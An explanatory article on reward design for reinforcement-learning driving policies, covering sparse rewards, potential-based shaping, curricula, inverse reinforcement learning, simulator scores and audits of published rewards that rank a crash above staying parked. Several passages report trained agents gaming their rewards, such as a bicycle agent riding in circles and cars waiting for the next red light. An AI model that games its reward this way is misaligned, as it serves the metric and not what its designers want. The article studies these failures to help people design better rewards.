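# Reward shaping, curriculum learning and inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

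## Driving as a reinforcement learning problem, and what each method changes

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards later. In autonomous driving, the program decides how the car steers, accelerates and brakes, and most of the training happens in simulators, where crashes do no damage. The people training it must write a formula that defines good driving, and they must arrange the training so that a program that starts by steering at random can learn to drive well.

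Reward shaping, curriculum learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) all act on the Markov decision process that models the driving task, but they differ in which part they change. Reward shaping adds terms to the reward function that guide the learner. Curriculum learning controls which traffic situations the learner practises on, and in what order. IRL infers the reward function from recordings of people driving.

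### A left turn as a Markov decision process

As an example, a car follows a 100-metre route through a junction without traffic lights. It drives on the right, has to turn left across a lane of oncoming traffic, and finishes 40 metres further on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin et al., 2025) ranks intersections among the most challenging tasks on structured roads, since vehicles' paths cross there and drivers have to negotiate priority. Researchers often use the left turn as a test. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), for instance, the car succeeds if it gets 20 metres past the intersection without a collision, and the required success probability is 0.9999.

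A Markov decision process describes such a drive with five parts. The state is everything relevant about the present moment: the car's position, heading and speed, and the positions and speeds of the oncoming cars. The action is what the car does next, here a steering angle and an acceleration chosen ten times a second. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action. They cover both the car's physics and the behaviour of the other drivers, who may or may not brake for it. The reward is a number that the car receives at each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

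The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A real car can't observe the full state, because a van may hide an oncoming motorcycle and no sensor can detect another driver's intentions. Li and colleagues describe the usual extension, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the car receives an observation instead of the full state.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to what it does. The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive, with later rewards possibly discounted. In the form that *Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses for this same manoeuvre, the return from step t to the last step T is

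$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

where r_k is the reward at step k. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The expectation runs over the chance behaviour of the traffic and also over the distribution of starting states, which is the part that a curriculum changes.

Researchers rarely specify the transition probabilities for traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined about 100 papers and found that over 80 percent used model-free methods, which learn from sampled drives alone. Li and colleagues describe proximal policy optimization (PPO) as one of the two dominant algorithms in recent driving work. PPO collects a batch of drives with the current policy, estimates whether each action led to a higher return than expected, and makes the better actions more probable and the worse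 ones less probable. It also clips the update, so there is no gain from moving an action's probability more than about 10 or 20 percent from its old value. This limits how much one misleading batch can worsen the policy.

### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

The most direct reward for the left turn is +1 on arrival, −1 on a collision and 0 at every other step. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) reports both terms in the driving literature, where the basic progress term rewards the car only when it reaches its goal and the simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision. The left-turn reward is sparse because it is nonzero only at rare events, whereas a dense reward is nonzero at nearly every step. The sparse reward is appealing because it contains almost nothing beyond the outcomes people care about.

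At an average of 5 metres per second, the drive takes 20 seconds, or 200 actions, which an untrained policy picks almost at random. If we generously assume that the policy has a 70 percent chance of getting through each second without leaving the road or hitting something, its chance of lasting all 20 seconds is 0.7 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 1,250. Even if it lasts that long, it may not arrive, because a car that alternates randomly between throttle and brake may hardly move.

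Almost every early drive therefore ends with a return of zero or less. The car can learn fairly quickly that staying parked avoids the −1 and earns 0, which is better than attempting a drive that nearly always ends in a crash. For this reason, *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a study of simple driving rewards, warns that any extra penalty for ending a drive badly has to be small enough that it does not punish the car, early in training, for starting to drive at all.

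When a drive does succeed, the learner has to work out which of its many decisions deserve the credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this credit assignment problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. In the left turn, the +1 arrives at step 200. Most of the 200 actions made little difference, and the one that mattered may have been the decision around step 120 to let a truck pass and take the gap behind it. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that most methods use recency as a rule of thumb, so actions close to the outcome get the credit whether or not they caused it. A crash in the middle of the junction will tend to count against the last half-second of steering, even though the mistake was entering the gap two seconds earlier.

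Pignatelli and colleagues also distinguish delayed rewards from sparse tasks, which the literature often confuses. Rewards are delayed when actions regularly change the outcome but the effect shows up late. A task is sparse when, in most states, no available action changes the outcome much. The left turn has both problems. The choice of gap takes seconds to show its effect, and if the policy is going to run off the road anyway, choosing the right gap doesn't improve the outcome. Researchers can rarely tell from experiments whether a failed training run lacked successful drives to learn from or failed to learn from the ones it had. Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers usually judge this only qualitatively.

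Delavari and colleagues list sparse rewards among the persistent challenges in simulated driving, and *SpikeCredit* (2026), which proposes a new credit-assignment mechanism, still treats them as a fundamental challenge for long-horizon control. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandva and colleagues, 2024) provides a good counterexample. Its simulator runs over a million steps per second and draws on more than 100,000 traffic scenes from a dataset by the self-driving company Waymo. Each simulated vehicle receives a reward of 1 for reaching the point where its recorded counterpart ended up and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for collisions in the reported experiments. After 15 hours of training with PPO, policies reached their goals 95 percent of the time on a set of 1,000 training scenes. Training on ten scenes took under three minutes, compared with roughly ten hours in Nocturne, an older simulator without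 GPU acceleration.

A sparse reward is therefore learnable when experience is easy enough to collect. This is probably partly because some recorded goals lie close to the start (by default the learner controls any vehicle more than 2 metres from its goal), so a random policy will sometimes reach them by chance. Kazemkhani and colleagues add that 95 percent is far below human ability and that their trained vehicles are extremely aggressive about reaching their goals, which fits a reward with no term for courtesy or comfort.

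### Which part each method touches

Reward shaping changes the reward. The designer starts with the true reward, which measures the outcomes people want from a drive, and adds a shaping reward to make learning easier. For the left turn, this might be 0.01 for every metre of progress along the route. A drive that creeps forward ten metres before time runs out now scores better than one where the car stays parked, and the feedback arrives a tenth of a second after the action that produced it. The reward in *Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2020) combines these two parts. It gives 4,000,000 for completing a left turn and deducts the same amount for coming closer than a safe distance to another vehicle. It then adds a penalty for straying from a reference speed and a "marching" reward that grows as the car gets nearer the goal. Additions like these can change which policy is best, unless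 they take a particular form based on a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

A curriculum normally leaves the reward alone and changes the distribution of starting situations or tasks. The car might first start 10 metres from the goal, already past the turn. That drive takes two seconds at 5 metres per second, and the same policy that had a 1 in 1,250 chance of lasting the full route now lasts about half the time. Once the car reaches the goal reliably, the starting point moves back to the middle of the junction, then to the approach, and finally to the full 100 metres. A curriculum can also keep the route fixed and vary the traffic, from an empty road to a steady stream of oncoming cars. *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) varies both the number of surrounding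 vehicles and the car's own task at the junction. The usual baseline is domain randomization, which draws scenarios at random throughout training. Some curricula also switch rewards between stages, as in a three-stage example that Li and colleagues describe, which makes them harder to distinguish from reward shaping.

IRL starts with a Markov decision process whose reward is unknown and looks for a reward function that explains demonstrations, which are recorded drives by a human or other expert. Given recordings of several hundred drivers at the junction, it might estimate how heavily they weigh speed, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and distance to the nearest oncoming car, often using a maximum-entropy model of how drivers choose. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual next step, in which a planner scores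 a set of possible trajectories with the inferred reward and picks the best. Imitation learning in its simplest form uses the same recordings to copy the drivers' actions without inferring what they were trying to achieve.

Shaping and curricula thus assume that the reward is correct. They help a learner find the policy that the reward ranks highest, so if the reward is wrong, the car learns the wrong behaviour sooner. IRL is for cases where nobody can write down a satisfactory reward, and a good policy must still be found after the reward is inferred. The methods overlap in practice. An inferred reward based on speed and distance is dense, so it may be easier to learn from than a +1 on arrival, and carelessly chosen shaping terms change the goal. But measuring how fast a policy learns does not show whether its reward was the right one.

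A goal can go wrong even without any hints in it. Jaeger and colleagues leave travel time out of their reward because the discount factor already supplies some urgency. How much urgency depends on the value of γ. Suppose the car stands at the junction, eight seconds from its goal. It can go now, with a probability p of a collision two seconds later, or wait ten seconds for a gap that is certainly safe. At ten steps per second, going now has the higher expected return whenever

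$$(1-p)\,\gamma^{80} - p\,\gamma^{20} > \gamma^{180}$$

With γ = 0.99 this holds for any p below about 22 percent, and with γ = 0.999 for any p below about 5 percent. No reasonable driver would accept either risk to save ten seconds. A better curriculum would not help, because a policy that takes the gap is doing what the reward and discount factor specify.

### Simulators and their scores

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from three simulators: GPUDrive, CARLA and nuPlan. All three allow closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions determine the situations it faces next. An open-loop test only compares the policy's output with a recording.

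CARLA is an open-source simulator built on Unreal Engine, with configurable towns, weather, traffic and sensors. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the public leaderboard's driving score as route completion, the percentage of the route that the car drives, multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. A car that completes 80 percent of a route with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 48.

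Entrants found a loophole in an earlier version of CARLA's scoring: they could score higher by choosing the right moment to stop the car than by finishing the route. In a hypothetical case, a car that has driven 70 percent of a route without an infraction has 70 points. If it would have one collision while finishing, which multiplies the score by 0.6, it would end with only 60. The organisers attributed the problem to the exponential form of the infraction score, which made driving on riskier for the score than stopping, and replaced it with a linear one.

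nuPlan starts its tests from real traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and each test, as *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes, is a 15-second simulation. The closed-loop score combines a weighted average with a set of multipliers. Time to collision and progress have weight 5 each, speed-limit compliance 4 and comfort 2, so a drive that is perfect except for a comfort score of zero gets 14/16, or 87.5 out of 100. The multipliers cover graver matters such as at-fault collisions and leaving the drivable area, and any one of them can bring the whole score to zero.

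nuPlan can simulate the other vehicles in two ways. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In reactive traffic, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula that sets acceleration from a desired speed and a time gap to the vehicle ahead, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log. Jaeger and colleagues ran the recorded human trajectories through both versions on 1,118 scenarios. The trajectories scored 93.5 under log replay and 80.3 in reactive traffic, presumably because the human drivers had responded to cars that now moved differently. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based vehicles with learned ones, on the grounds that a car-following rule does not capture realistic interaction. In the left turn, reactive traffic may slow for a car that edges into a gap, but replayed traffic never does, so a policy that looks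 assertive in reactive traffic can look reckless under log replay.

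## Writing a driving reward and checking what it prefers

The designer of a driving reward has to decide which outcomes of a drive count, how to measure them, and how to trade them off. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) call these outcomes attributes in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Their list includes progress to the destination, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel use, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and people who live along the road would weigh these differently, so the right reward may vary by region or owner.

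### Attributes, measurements and weights

Published rewards cover only part of that list. Abouelazm and colleagues sorted the terms in the driving literature into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and cite nine papers with no comfort term. The measurements are often crude. A fixed collision penalty is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, so some designers raise the penalty with the speed at impact, or add a smaller one whenever the time to collision drops below a threshold. Many designers measure progress as speed, which also rewards driving fast in the wrong direction; measuring distance along the route avoids this.

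Most designers then add the terms together, some of them with weights:

$$r = w_{\text{safety}}\,r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{progress}}\,r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\,r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{rules}}\,r_{\text{rules}}$$

The weights have to convert between units, and there is no obvious rate at which metres of progress should offset hard braking. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation already values small reductions in the risk of death this way, at $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Another option is to rank the goals, so that the car considers comfort only among actions that are safe enough. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a strict ranking still needs hand-tuned thresholds and can't treat two goals as equally important.

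Even progress is difficult to define. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route covered, so a complete drive scores 1. One ride service always stops exactly halfway. Another reaches the destination on half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5 because every metre counts equally, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. Rewarding only arrival would separate them, with 0 for the first service and 0.5 for the second, but it would also treat a drop-off 50 metres from the door as a complete failure. The value of a drop-off point depends on the passenger's plans. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by stopping short than someone going there for a snack, and the car usually can't tell why the passenger is going.

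### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues offer eight checks rather than a finished reward. A designer can run them on any reward, mostly without training a policy. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward includes hints on how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | A penalty for every lane change |
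| Preference ordering | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from people | A crash halfway scores above staying parked |
| Indifference points | The reward tolerates more risk than people do | One collision per kilometre is acceptable |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies share a bad habit that raises their return | Driving in circles to collect progress reward |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term | Nothing discourages violent braking |
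| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward until training goes well | Raising the speed weight because the car dawdles |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits part of the task | No discount factor or time step |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mainly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive. For the other nine, they had to ask the papers' authors for the missing details.

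They judged that 13 of the 19 rewards clearly contained shaping and that two more arguably did. The shaping encouraged behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each is usually desirable, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 shaped rewards came from the closely studied papers, and none of those eight papers separated the shaping reward from the true reward or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy.

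### A crash halfway against a parked car

The second check uses preferences between pairs of drives, because people find it hard to score a drive but easy to say which of two is better. If people prefer drive B to drive A, the return G should satisfy G(A) < G(B), and a single pair that violates this reveals a flaw in the reward. Knox and colleagues compared a drive in which the car never leaves its parking place, which anyone would prefer, with one that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination.

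They could estimate both returns for only nine of the ten rewards, because collisions appeared impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

A 2019 reward for urban driving by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka gives a car that crashes halfway along a route a much higher total than one that stays parked. Every tenth of a second, the car receives its speed in metres per second, minus 0.1 for time. It loses 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving its lane. Suppose a car drives half of a 125-metre route at 5 metres per second, then leaves its lane and crashes. It receives 625 for speed over 125 steps and loses 12.5 for time, 10 for the collision and 1 for leaving the lane, for a total of 601.5. A car that stays parked until the 50-second limit gets −50. At 5 metres per second, about 0.2 seconds of driving offsets the collision penalty.

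These estimates ignore discounting, which Knox and colleagues regard as an aid to learning and not part of the task. Including it would generally make the crash look better from the start of the drive. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty 30 seconds away counts for about 5 percent of its undiscounted value, while progress in the first few seconds counts almost in full.

### How much driving a collision is worth

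The two rewards that passed this test could still tolerate far too much risk. To find out how much, Knox and colleagues added a successful drive and asked at what probability of success p the reward is indifferent between setting off and staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

At that point, there are p/(1−p) successful drives for every crash. A successful drive covers the full route length L and a crash covers half of it, so the distance driven per collision is

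$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

On a 10-kilometre route with a reward of +1 per kilometre and −20 for a collision, a completed drive returns 10, a crash halfway returns 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked returns 0. If p is the probability of completing the route, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when 10p − 15(1−p) = 0, which gives p = 0.6. The car then completes an average of 1.5 drives per crash, so it travels 15 + 5 = 20 kilometres per crash. A car that crashes every 21 kilometres therefore scores better than one that stays parked.

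The same steps give a general rule. With a reward of a per kilometre and a collision penalty of C, success returns aL and a crash halfway returns aL/2 − C. Setting the parked return to 0 gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C - aL/2}{aL} = \frac{C}{aL} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = \frac{C}{a}$$

The tolerated distance per collision is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. The length of the route cancels out as long as C is larger than aL/2. Otherwise, the crash scores at least as well as staying parked. Scaling the whole reward doesn't change the tolerated distance, but penalising the car for standing still reduces it. If the parked car in the example loses 5 for running out of time, p falls to 0.4 and the tolerated distance drops from 20 kilometres to under 12.

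One of the two rewards that passed the ordering check came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on intersections with blocked views. It gives +1 for arrival, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for success, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash, so driving and staying parked have equal expected return when the probability of success, p, is about 0.83. On a route of about 20 metres, that amounts to one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

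The other was LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, with a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. The penalty is less severe than it looks, because the route is only about 40 metres long and a parked car loses 120 by the time limit. Success returns about −31 and a crash about −2,342 (the paper's appendix prints −515.71, which does not fit its own result). Driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when the probability of success is p = 0.9617, or one collision per 1.02 kilometres.

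Knox and colleagues compared the rewards with drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, whose collision rate they estimated by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37. The result is roughly one collision per 2,000 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that, and even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. The comparison is loose, because a simulator registers scrapes that nobody would report to the police and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

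The indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. If the car can avoid a collision by giving up almost no reward, a good policy will do so even when the penalty is small, because a crash also ends the drive and forfeits the remaining reward. The ratio matters when the car has to give up progress to be safe, such as when it waits for a larger gap in oncoming traffic or decides whether to set off in heavy snow.

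### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from learning?

By the rule above, a reward of +1 per kilometre needs a collision penalty of about 2,000 just to match the drunk teenagers, and far more to match an ordinary driver. The obvious objection is that a penalty this large would give an untrained car a far stronger reason to stay parked, which it can learn to do even when the penalty is only 1. Once it stops moving, it gathers no experience to learn from.

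*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes simulated cars that freeze on the road when they receive collision penalties, and recommends more positive reward early on and more random exploration. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that PPO settled at near-zero speed under a reward that only penalised collisions. This case is more extreme because the reward gives the car no reason to move, even after it has learned to drive well.

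Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or that the designer can add explicit shaping. They also argue that a lenient penalty has no stable justification, because whether a penalty stops the car from driving depends on how good the current policy is. The penalty would have to rise as the policy improved, whereas the task itself should stay the same. They propose fixing the true penalty at a level suitable for real roads and raising the training penalty gradually to that level. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) similarly scales its collision penalty with training progress.

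This is a good answer to the argument for a permanently weak penalty, but Knox and colleagues left a demonstration that it works to future work. The gradual increase also has to end at the true value. If training becomes unstable and the designer stops at a tenth of that value, the final policy has learned to accept ten times the collision rate the designer intended.

### Tuning the reward until the car drives well

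Researchers explained how they had designed the rewards in eight of the closely studied papers, and in all eight they had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This process tends to catch spectacular loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found none in the papers, but subtler ones can survive. Jaeger and colleagues found that cars trained with an older reward called Roach would wait at traffic lights for the next red phase, because the reward for standing at a red light was high and waiting carried no risk of a collision.

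Tuning can also fit the reward to the learning algorithm instead of the task. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). One reward worked well at 0.8 but badly at 0.99.

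Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same world. Of the 22 whose results allowed the comparison, 15 discarded a reward that, under at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted. More seriously, 53 percent of all participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts.

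The most common cause was that people rated each state by how good it seemed and forgot that the agent adds up the ratings. One participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Driving rewards that score a crash above staying parked have the same problem. A penalty of 10 seems harsh next to a reward of 5, but it barely changes the total once the car has collected that reward more than a hundred times.

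A grid world is much simpler than traffic, and 17 of the participants were doctoral students, so the percentages may not carry over to driving teams. But the participants had a clear task and only four numbers to choose. Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and for correcting the true reward when designers see from a trained policy's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

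### Whether practice has changed

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues is the closest thing to a later audit. They found that most designers still added reward terms together without weights, and that those who used weights often tuned them by hand. The only method they found for validating a reward was Knox and colleagues' list of checks, which they considered hard to apply by hand in complex traffic. However, their sample overlaps with the earlier survey's, and they did not recalculate the indifference points, so the review is weak evidence about newer work.

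Some recent papers publish enough numbers for a rough calculation. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a car that stays parked gets 0 and we leave out the smaller terms, driving and staying parked score equally when the chance of hitting a vehicle is 25/35 per route, or one collision per 1.4 routes. For pedestrians and cyclists, the figure is one per 1.6 routes. Any positive reward for progress along the way lowers both figures. Safe reinforcement learning usually also limits risk through a separate cost function, so a car trained this way may be far more careful than its reward implies.

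In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give drivers 0.25 for each waypoint they reach along the route and deduct C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. They draw C at random between 0 and 1 to fill the simulation with different kinds of drivers. Even for the most careful driver, with C = 1, a collision at 10 metres per second deducts only 2, the reward for eight waypoints. If the waypoints were 100 metres apart, that driver would break even with one collision every 0.8 kilometres, slightly worse than LeTS-Drive in 2019.

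*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) handles collisions differently, by scoring driving in 3.2-second chunks and replacing a chunk's reward with −5 if the car crashes at any point in it. Otherwise, the reward is progress multiplied by factors for speed, comfort, time to collision and other qualities, so poor driving reduces it. Within a chunk, a crash therefore scores lower than staying parked, but the car keeps the reward from earlier chunks.

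Designers still choose the numbers by judgement. *CORAL* (2026), a system for urban driving, describes its crash penalty and most of its other coefficients as hand-set constants. Its arrival bonus grows with each stage of training while the crash penalty stays fixed, so the penalty shrinks relative to the bonus as the car improves. This is the opposite of what Knox and colleagues recommend, although the system also changes the weights of its other terms between stages.

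Designers now have better tools for finding such problems. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for traffic scenes in which a proposed reward leads to bad driving. The useful scenes don't always look difficult, and one that produced a crash was a nearly empty road with two other cars. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses formal verification software to check a reward before training, for example to confirm that progress can never make up for unsafe driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the preference check into a score that measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's.

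Language models have also started to do the trial and error, writing a reward as code, training a policy, reading the results and revising the code. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, the generated rewards used the same categories as the hand-written one, namely progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such systems on simulated robots. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's arm while pressing with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters and no driving tasks, so it can't show how often this would happen on roads, but automating the loop clearly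 does not remove the need to check which behavior the reward favors.

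## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Knox and colleagues first check for hints that could change which policy is best. A designer can rule this out by building the hints from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. At each step, the car receives the change in that number, adjusted for discounting. The same policies are then best under the shaped and true rewards, even if the designer chose the numbers badly. Researchers call this property policy invariance.

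### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard warning about careless shaping rewards comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained an agent to balance on a bicycle while riding it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

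A car can also collect reward by driving in loops if it earns +1 for every metre it moves closer to its goal and gets no penalty for moving away. A loop that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 per lap, whereas arriving earns +1 once. If the car also gets −1 for every metre it moves away, the lap earns 0.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a version with a small penalty for moving. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the hint adds 3 for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the hint also subtracts 3 for every step back, the pair of steps earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the hint.

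Rewarding a good position at every step causes a similar problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, distinguishes between rewarding the value of a potential and rewarding only its improvement. A car that received a reward of 0.5 at every step for being halfway along its route could stop there and keep receiving it.

### Why the hints cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this bookkeeping into a theorem. Let Φ(s) be any function of the state. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives the true reward plus

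$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this does to the return, take a drive of three steps. The discounted hints add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The car receives γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and pays the same amount when it leaves. The terms for s₂ cancel in the same way, and only the two ends remain. For a drive of N steps,

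$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the drive began, which the policy doesn't control. If the other term is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every drive. The expected returns of all policies then shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the gap between their expected return and the best policy's doesn't change.

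In a task that never ends, the end term vanishes if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γ^N shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, such as a drive, the designer has to set Φ to zero at the end.

The cancellation doesn't depend on what the policy can observe, so a simulator can compute Φ from the position of a motorcycle hidden behind a van, even if the policy never receives that position.

The theorem also preserves mistakes in the true reward. If a car would accept a 22 percent risk of collision to save ten seconds before shaping, it will accept the same risk afterwards. (This invariance is also one reason why recordings of good driving cannot single out the reward behind them.)

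### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved that any hint not of this form makes a worse policy look best in at least one task, though it may be harmless in the task at hand. The only exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, which never changes the best policy.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two routes lead from the same start to the same end, and the second is better by 1 before any hints are added. If the hints add up to 3 on the first route and 0 on the second, they reverse the choice. Hints from a potential can't reverse it because they add up to the same total on both routes.

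A penalty of 0.01 for each lane change is not potential-based. It might still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular simulator, if every lane change worth making adds more than 0.01 to the return. But the designer would have to show this for that simulator, and again after changing the traffic.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews other shaping methods that leave the best policy unchanged under extra assumptions. One method allows a wide range of bonuses as long as it deducts their full amount by the end of the episode and no deduction depends on later bonuses. Another corrects the bonuses during training so that actions that are worse under the true reward stay worse. This correction relies on the learner's own estimates of how good each action is, and its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

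### The left turn with distance as the potential

For the 100-metre left turn, the obvious potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. With γ = 0.99, a car that stands still 100 metres from the goal receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. If it advances 1 metre in a step, which is 10 metres per second at ten steps a second, it receives 0.99 × (−99) + 100 = 1.99.

| Distance to goal | Reverse 1 m | Stand still | Advance 1 m |
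|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 50 m | −0.49 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 10 m | −0.89 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

A car that parks at the start collects a shaping reward of 1 per step. Over an endless episode, its discounted total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A car that advances 1 metre per step collects 1.99 on the first step, slightly less on each later one, and 1 on the hundredth, when it arrives. Its discounted total is also 100, because both cars started at Φ = −100. Their returns differ only by the true reward for arriving, so the car that drives has the higher return.

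### Why the potential has to be zero when a drive stops

In practice, drives end at a collision, the goal or a time limit. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how the potential of the final state can then change the best policy. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

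Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem to the states just before the end. His solution is to set the potential of each drive's final state to zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in drives that pass through it.

In the left-turn example, a time limit can easily cause this error. Suppose the simulator cuts every drive off after 30 seconds, or 300 steps, and the designer uses minus the distance to the goal as the potential throughout. A car that stays parked ends with a leftover term of 0.99³⁰⁰ × (−100) = −4.9. Another car drives 90 metres at 5 metres per second and hits a vehicle 10 metres from the goal. Its leftover term is 0.99¹⁸⁰ × (−10) = −1.6, and the discounted collision penalty is about −0.2. After adding the 100 that both cars get for their starting point, the crash scores 98.2 and the parked car 95.1. The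 shaping has reversed the correct ranking given by the true reward.

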